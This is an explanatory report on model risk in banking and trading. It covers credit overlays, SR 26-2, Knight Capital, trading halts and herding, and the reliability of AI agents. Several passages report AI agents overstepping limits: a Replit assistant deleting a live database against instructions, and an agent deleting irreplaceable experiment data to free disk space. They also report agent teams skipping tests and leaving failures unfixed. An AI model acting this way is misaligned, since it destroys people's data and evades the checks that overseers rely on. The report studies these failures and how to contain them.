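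Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it and compares its predictions with what borrowers did. If the two differ too much, the bank may recalibrate the model, rebuild it or apply an overlay (a manual adjustment to its output). Suppose a lender has 100,000 loans and its model predicts that 3,000 borrowers will default. The lender's economists expect a recession, but the model has no data on recessions, so managers raise the forecast by half to 4,500. At a loss of £5,000 per default, the lender sets aside £22.5 million instead of £15 million.

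A year later, 3,600 borrowers have defaulted. The model's forecast was 600 too low, and the overlay made it 900 too high, but the lender can see this only if it kept both figures. An overlay is quick to apply and can take account of news that no model has been trained on. However, this one raises every borrower's estimated risk by the same proportion, so it doesn't help the lender decide which borrowers to refuse. An overlay can also hide a failing model for years if nobody has to justify renewing the overlay.

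SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. This probably makes it harder for an examiner to insist on a missing test before the bank has suffered a loss. However, describing the guidance as non-binding may not settle whether it is a rule. The older guidance was not formally binding either, but the US Government Accountability Office concluded that it was in effect a rule, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

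### Whether to leave out generative AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators say they excluded these models because they are new and changing rapidly. They leave each bank to decide, through its own risk management, what controls such systems need.

Supporters of the exclusion think the old guidance had become an obstacle. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had gradually applied the guidance to things it was never meant for. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association complained of "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty". A contributor to American Banker makes a technical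 argument in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. A bank can validate a credit model before using it because the model's inputs and method are fixed. But suppliers keep updating generative models and employees keep finding new uses for them, so the results of a test before release soon go out of date.

Critics reply that the regulators removed one set of expectations without replacing it. One critic, writing in American Banker, agrees that the old guidance fitted language models badly, but expects examiners to ask banks how they test and challenge these systems anyway. In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, Johnson, who heads a trade group for consumer banks, considers many of the old principles a good starting point and suggests that banks could make up for weaker tests before release with continuous monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

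The technical argument seems sound but too narrow to justify the whole exclusion. It shows that validating a changing system once, before release, is not enough. A bank can still rank such a system by materiality, have independent experts challenge it, and compare its answers with outcomes.

The scope of the exclusion is also unclear. Kelly takes it to cover only generative systems that do not produce numerical estimates, but the footnote does not include that condition. Read literally, the footnote would exclude a language model that estimates a borrower's chance of default, while the guidance would still cover a simpler model doing the same job.

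In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the three regulators would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned in June, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and there was no sign of it by early December. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request that the FDIC has issued on how it examines banks' information technology. In November the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners that deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. The framework imposes no new requirements on banks and does not bind the other two regulators.

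### Programs that move their own market

A trading program's orders change prices, whereas a credit model's forecast does not usually affect whether a borrower loses their job. On 6 May 2010, an American fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target rate of sale was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

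US regulators reconstructed the "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. High-speed traders bought futures contracts from an automated selling program and quickly passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. Prices plunged until the exchange's safety system paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Futures prices then steadied and began to recover. Some shares briefly traded at one cent. Researchers still dispute how much of the crash the selling program caused.

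A test on old data would not have revealed the feedback, because recorded prices do not change in response to the tested program's orders. A firm can simulate the response, but the result depends on assumptions about how other traders will react. Trading firms and exchanges therefore rely heavily on simple limits that work even when the program's logic is wrong.

### Knight Capital

The best-known case for such limits is the failure of Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. It involved ordinary software that did not learn from data. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the failure in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

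Knight's order system had an old feature called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's full order was complete. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left it in the system. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and no second person checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, that server was still running the old code, so the setting started Power Peg.

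Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million. Within days, outside investors had to rescue the firm.

Several ordinary safeguards would have limited the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. While searching for the fault, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it, and at that morning's average pace Knight would have reached the limit in about one second.

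### Order limits, price collars and kill switches

The SEC's Market Access Rule already required automatic limits when Knight failed, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking it. The EU's detailed rules came later. They form part of a law on financial markets called MiFID II, have applied since 2018, and cover several of the weaknesses that ruined Knight:

| Control | United States | European Union |
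|---|---|---|
| Order and exposure limits | Brokers must block orders that exceed preset size, credit or capital limits | Trading firms must cap the value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send |
| Price collar, which rejects orders too far from the market price | Brokers must reject orders outside preset price limits | Trading firms must block or cancel such orders |
| Kill switch, which cancels a firm's open orders | The Market Access Rule does not name one, but exchanges offer them | Trading firms must be able to cancel all their open orders at once |
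| Monitoring | Brokers must review their controls regularly, and the chief executive certifies them every year | Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event |
| New programs | Regulation SCI, from 2014, sets testing standards for exchanges but not for most brokers | Trading firms must test separately from live markets, then start within preset limits |

In 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. American firms like Knight therefore still have more freedom than exchanges in how they install new software.

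Limits work best when nobody can override them. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that sells large orders in small pieces. It had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order, and share prices across Europe fell sharply. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million and found that it had no control that would have rejected the entire order. The trader had also been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it.

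Setting a limit on orders involves the same tradeoff between false alarms and delay as setting a hospital alarm. Suppose a firm normally sends orders worth up to $40 million a minute and sets its limit at $50 million a minute. The limit will stop a runaway program within a minute, but it will also stop programs that are working properly on the busiest days, when the firm may most need to trade. A $500 million limit would cause few false stops, but a fault could do ten times as much damage.

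A kill switch is cruder still, because it cancels open orders but leaves the firm with everything it has already bought or sold. A firm that stops after buying shares but before selling matching futures is exposed to a fall in prices. Firms can also make a crisis worse by stopping together. In the 2010 crash, many automated traders paused when prices moved too fast, which protected each of them but left few buyers. Firms therefore have reason to rehearse a shutdown, including who may press the switch and what happens to the remaining positions. Supervisors have begun to ask for the same control over AI. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that American regulators want to know how banks would shut down autonomous systems.

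### Trading halts

Exchanges can also stop everyone at once. In the United States, a fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close triggers a market-wide halt in shares:

| Fall in the index | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, under the same condition |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day, at any time |

Individual shares have tighter limits. During most of the day, a large company's shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the best offers stay at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. In the EU, exchanges must be able to interrupt trading when prices move sharply, but each sets its own thresholds, and there is no halt across all markets. A 2024 amendment also requires exchanges to publish the principles behind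 their thresholds.

A halt gives people time to find out whether a price reflects news or a fault, and gives buyers time to arrive. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. The index still closed more than 7% down on three of those days, but this does not prove that the halts failed, because there was plenty of bad news about the pandemic.

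Halts can also interfere with one another. The SEC counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds on 24 August 2015. Traders keep the price of such a fund in line by comparing it with the prices of the shares the fund holds. They could not do this reliably while many of those shares were not trading, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

#### Orders that arrive early because a halt is near

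Suppose a fund must raise £50 million today to repay its investors. The market is down 6.5%, and trading will halt temporarily if the fall reaches 7%. If the fund waits, it may be unable to sell, so it sells now and pushes the market closer to the limit. Other funds sell for the same reason. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, use a mathematical model of a market to show that a trading halt can make prices more volatile even when every trader behaves sensibly. In their model, the halt rule narrows the range of prices over the day, but the market reaches the threshold for a halt more often than it would without the rule.

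Real markets offer some support. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far each share's price could move in a day. Prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they did so near the lower limit, which matters more in a crash. A daily price limit also differs from a trading halt because trading can continue at the limit.

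In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later it hit both again within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. Each time trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day. In the United States, the second halt comes six percentage points after the first and lasts only 15 minutes. Chinese shares had other reasons to fall that week, so the episode cannot show how much of the selling the rule caused, but it suggests that the thresholds should not be close together.

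### Sound models that fail together

Firms can pass every test described so far and still cause a crisis together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 funds hold the same bonds. Each fund's model sells £100 million of them whenever their price drops by 2%, and each sale lowers the price by 0.1%. A fund that tests its model alone finds nothing wrong. But when all 20 sell, the price drops by another 2%, which triggers another round of sales. This continues until other buyers step in or the funds run out of bonds. With only ten such funds, the first round would lower the price by 1% and the selling would stop, but a fund can't tell from its own tests which of these two markets it is in.

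Something similar probably happened in August 2007. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of buying shares that had recently done badly and selling those that had done well. The strategy lost 6.85% over three days and gained 5.92% on the fourth, while there was little sign of trouble in the overall market. They suggest that one large fund sold its holdings quickly, and that the resulting price changes forced funds with similar holdings to sell too. They inferred this from prices because the funds' trades were secret.

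AI could make such episodes more likely if many firms use the same data, suppliers or underlying model. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in 2024 that a few widely used generative models could lead to herding, according to American Banker's *Bank regulators have concepts of a plan to deal with AI*. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025) made the same point in *Financial Stability in Focus* and added that a shared weakness could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risk. It also said that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act in ways that make stress more likely.

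*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports a Federal Reserve experiment that gave language models a classic test of herding, in which traders can either follow their own information or copy those before them. The models relied on their own information more than people had. But telling them to maximise profit, the usual goal of a trading firm, could lead them to herd. Because each trader received separate information, the experiment did not test the situation that worries regulators most, in which models draw similar conclusions from the same data without copying anyone.

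Nobody yet knows how similar firms' models are. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data. In 2026 it consulted on 12 sound practices for adopting AI. Judging by their headings, the practices, which Kelly lists, concern how each firm governs its own systems. The heading on outside suppliers is the most relevant to the problem of shared models. SR 26-2 likewise asks a bank to look for data and assumptions that its own models share, but a bank cannot inspect its competitors' models.

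Regulators can examine many firms together. In an exercise that ended in November 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same imaginary market shock. It then combined their answers and, in a second round, asked the firms how they would respond to the consequences. Some funds had counted on extra loans from banks to get through the shock, but the banks planned to lend less than the funds expected.

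## Language models and AI agents in these sectors

About 1,500 employees at DBS, a bank in Singapore, use AI agents to draft credit assessments of companies, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026). An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through many steps. It might look up a company's accounts, add up its debts, write a summary and file the result. The number of users doesn't measure how often the drafts are right.

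It is harder to establish that an AI agent is safe and reliable than to do so for an ordinary credit model, which receives the same few fields for every applicant. Employees can ask an agent almost anything, so nobody can list all its possible inputs. The same request can also produce different answers, even with the model's deliberate randomness turned off, because small rounding differences on the supplier's computers can change the text. The supplier can replace the model, and one faulty release can reach thousands of hospitals and banks on the same day.

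### Repeated runs and long tasks

If an agent completes a task correctly 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance that all eight of eight runs succeed is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Long tasks have the same problem within a single run. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. The chance falls below one half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

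In practice, an agent's runs are not independent, because some tasks are easy for it and others are beyond it. In *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports giving 26 models 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, five times each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 64% of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 64% chance of success, it would have solved 11% of the questions all five times and 99% at least once. It actually solved 41% all five times and 81% at least once. The 40% it solved on only some attempts are the most troublesome for an owner, because an agent can pass a single test on them by luck.

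Steps within a run also depend on each other. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake.

This clustering can make the simple formula wrong in either direction. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of 20 linked office tasks. Multiplying the success rates of the separate tasks gave a predicted success rate of 41% for whole chains. The actual rate was 74%, after the researchers excluded chains that no model had passed. Part of the difference arose because the grading checked only the final answer and the earlier results that later ones depended on. *Beyond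 pass@1* (2026) found the opposite for one model, which succeeded on 22% of long tasks when the formula predicted 33%.

Agents that correct their own errors do much better. If the agent with 100 steps repairs 80% of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps leave an error behind, and its chance of success rises from 37% to 82%. But agents usually need outside feedback to find their mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by rereading it without such feedback. In Rahman and colleagues' data, software agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered because failed tests and error messages exposed them. Agents operating a computer more often noticed a mistake but failed to recover from it.

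Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model to find mistakes and used it to pick the best of several runs. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on computer tasks, though only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs. A bank could use the method to draft reports, but not to send payments, because each run would send a real payment.

### Whether agents are becoming more consistent

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and changed data formats. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but the researchers' measure of reliability improved only slightly. Most models coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request.

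The score deliberately leaves out accuracy, so it is narrower than reliability as defined at the start. An agent that fails a task on all five runs scores 1 out of 1 for consistency on that task, while one that succeeds on four of five scores 0.36. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a results table for one of the two test sets, lists two agents with the same overall score of 0.82, although one answered 76.2% of questions correctly and the other 25.7%. A hospital would not consider them equally dependable, so a buyer needs to see both the score and the accuracy.

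The share of tasks that an agent solves on every attempt reflects both accuracy and consistency, and it has risen since the summer. In August 2026, the best model in the spreadsheet test solved 54% of the questions on all five attempts. By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 62.5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*. The test has 80 questions, so this is a gain of about seven questions, and the best model still failed at least once on 30.

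### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis also tests how often models give a wrong answer when they could have admitted that they did not know. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including business and the humanities. The result, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions left unanswered.

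In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The firm also reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that month and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

These figures are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. A model with a lower rate can therefore give more wrong answers. Suppose one model knows 900 of 1,000 answers and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, which gives 50 wrong answers. Another knows only 400 and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest, which gives 66 wrong answers and leaves 534 questions for a person to look up. The test measures recall of difficult facts, so the rates may be quite different for an assistant that looks up a hospital's own guidelines. It also does not show whether a wrong answer was a guess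 or a false belief.

Abstention would help if models could identify their doubtful answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate more closely than earlier models' did. On one of the two test sets, however, it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for some of the newest models it was worse. Conformal prediction can set a cut-off for abstaining with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee holds only if new requests resemble those used to set the cut-off. A hospital can more easily require the model to cite a passage from an approved document and reject any answer that doesn't.

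### When no agent checks the whole

Companies often divide a large task among several agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects safety by asking agents to build a program that decides whether to treat intensive care patients for sepsis. One agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

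Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they discovered fewer of its failures. They were also less likely to fix a failure they had discovered if it lay outside their own part. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. This is a statistical association, but an experiment supports the explanation. When one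 agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it, the share of cases caught rose by about 26 points. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to about 32 points. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

The measure has a weakness, because a program that treated everybody would catch every case. The teams' figures were lower partly because they kept closer to the budget, as they were also instructed to do. In the news task, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. All the models were made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. Still, a bank or hospital can easily copy the remedy by making one agent and one employee responsible for the final result.

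### When the supplier changes the model or goes offline

A new version of a model can behave very differently from the old one. On the guessing test, where lower is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 51% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Despite the improvement, a hospital that had set up its checks around the old model would have to test them again. Regulators offer little specific help so far, since the FDA's discussion paper sets no requirements and SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

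The first defence is to pin the version, which means setting the supplier's service to use one named release. This gives the owner time to test the next release, but only until the supplier retires the old one. Pinning may also not prevent every change. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests a hidden change in the supplier's systems as the cause, but with only one run each day, ordinary variation between runs could explain the result just as well.

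Owners therefore have to run each test many times. They need about 69 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Repeating a test does not reveal an error that the model makes every time. In more than half of the failures that Artificial Analysis classified in the spreadsheet test, the model had chosen a wrong interpretation early on, and it could choose the same one in all five runs.

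*RADE* (2026) suggests measuring an update by the share of requests in a fixed regression set for which the new version chooses a different kind of outcome from the old one, such as answering instead of passing the case to a person. The owner should first compare repeated runs of the old version to get a baseline, because its outcomes can also vary. If it answers a borderline request 90% of the time and passes it on 10% of the time, two runs will differ on that request 18% of the time.

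*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an agent is suspended as soon as its supplier releases a new version and restored only after it passes its tests again. The rule makes sense when the new version replaces the old one automatically. It seems excessive for an agent pinned to the old version, because the bank would lose a working system even though nothing in it had changed.

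A second language model supplier helps mainly with outages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two suppliers is offline 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be offline together for about 13 minutes a year. But both suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company, and when a large supplier fails, its other customers may all switch to the same alternative and overload it. The second model also needs its own tests and perhaps its own instructions. A ward that relies on a language model to summarise patients' notes still needs staff who can find what they need in the notes without it.

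### Limiting what an agent can do

Hsu and colleagues sort financial agents by how independently they act and by what takes over when they cannot continue:

| What the agent does | Example | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Only makes suggestions | Drafts a summary of a company's results | None needed; a person does the work |
| Helps with single actions | Drafts an email to a client | The person who asked for it |
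| Carries out many steps, with approval for each important one | Fills in a loan application | The person who approves the steps |
| Handles a whole task and asks for help when unsure | Closes low-risk alerts about suspicious trades | A person, after a handover |
| Acts without approval at the time | Blocks card payments | A safe state that engineers have tested; a person hears afterwards |

They consider the handover in the fourth row the main source of risk. An agent that stops after step 12 of 20 leaves more to sort out than a car that stops at the roadside. For example, it may have changed a customer's address in one system but not in another. Whoever takes over needs a record of every completed step and a way to undo each one.

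Written instructions are a weak way to prevent harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although it had been instructed not to. Running the assistant from an account without permission to delete data would have prevented the deletion. Limits also have to cover totals, because an agent that may refund up to £50 at a time can still lose £500,000 in 10,000 refunds. Knight Capital's program similarly caused its losses through millions of small trades.

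Permissions matter even more when many agents share a platform. The American bank BNY says that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its platform, Eliza. Hsu and colleagues warn that on such platforms, one template that gives too much access would put the same fault into every agent. They propose that the platform's software limit what any agent can do. Their paper is a working draft, and they do not report how well such a limit works.

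Ordinary code can check an agent's output without sharing the model's weaknesses. It can confirm that the figures in a credit assessment add up, that an account number exists, or that a drug dose is within the permitted range, but it cannot judge whether a borrower's business plan is sensible. Such checks might still prevent many failures. In 77% of the failed chains in Wan and colleagues' main comparison, the agent did the work correctly and went wrong only in delivering the final answer, for example by leaving out a reference number.

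Making actions reversible limits the damage from harmful actions that other safeguards miss. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest folder it found and then completed its task. The folder held the only copy of the data from an experiment that had taken weeks, yet the test recorded the run as a success. A daily backup would have saved most of the data. Similarly, a bank can hold an agent's payments for an hour before sending them, so that it can still cancel them. But nobody can take back a confidential email, so such actions need approval beforehand.

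Human approval takes a lot of time. The payments company Stripe says it merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week after human review. At an assumed 15 minutes each, those reviews would take 325 hours, or about eight people working full time, not counting rejected changes. If reviewers have less time, they may approve almost everything. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking approval logs for this. A bank could also add a few changes with known faults, without telling the reviewers, and count how many they catch.

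### A proposal for monitoring agents in two layers

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes combining automatic alerts with human judgement. In the first layer, a detector for each stream of data flags inputs unlike those the agent learned from. An alert starts the second layer, which shows a human operator how the agent is handling the input, for instance through its written reasoning. The operator then lets the agent continue, interrupts it or switches to a fallback.

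In their example, an agent watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. The detector flags an unfamiliar pressure reading. The operator reads the agent's reasoning, sees that it has recognised a possible leak and started a cautious response, and lets it continue. Without the second layer, the operator would know only that the reading was unusual.

No experiment yet supports the combination. Flehmig and colleagues derived it from earlier research and describe it as a conceptual blueprint that lacks extensive empirical validation. Both layers have known faults. Detectors raise many false alarms, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so an operator could read a convincing explanation and approve a mistake. Because a person has to read the explanation, the combination is also too slow for decisions that must be made within seconds.

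The first layer has a further difficulty with language models, because a bank usually does not know what data its supplier's model was trained on and can only compare new requests with its own earlier ones. Many failures also begin with ordinary inputs. The detector would miss an agent that misreads a familiar spreadsheet and builds on the mistake, and the operator would never see the agent's reasoning. A bank that tries the proposal should therefore also have people review a random sample of the runs that raised no alert.
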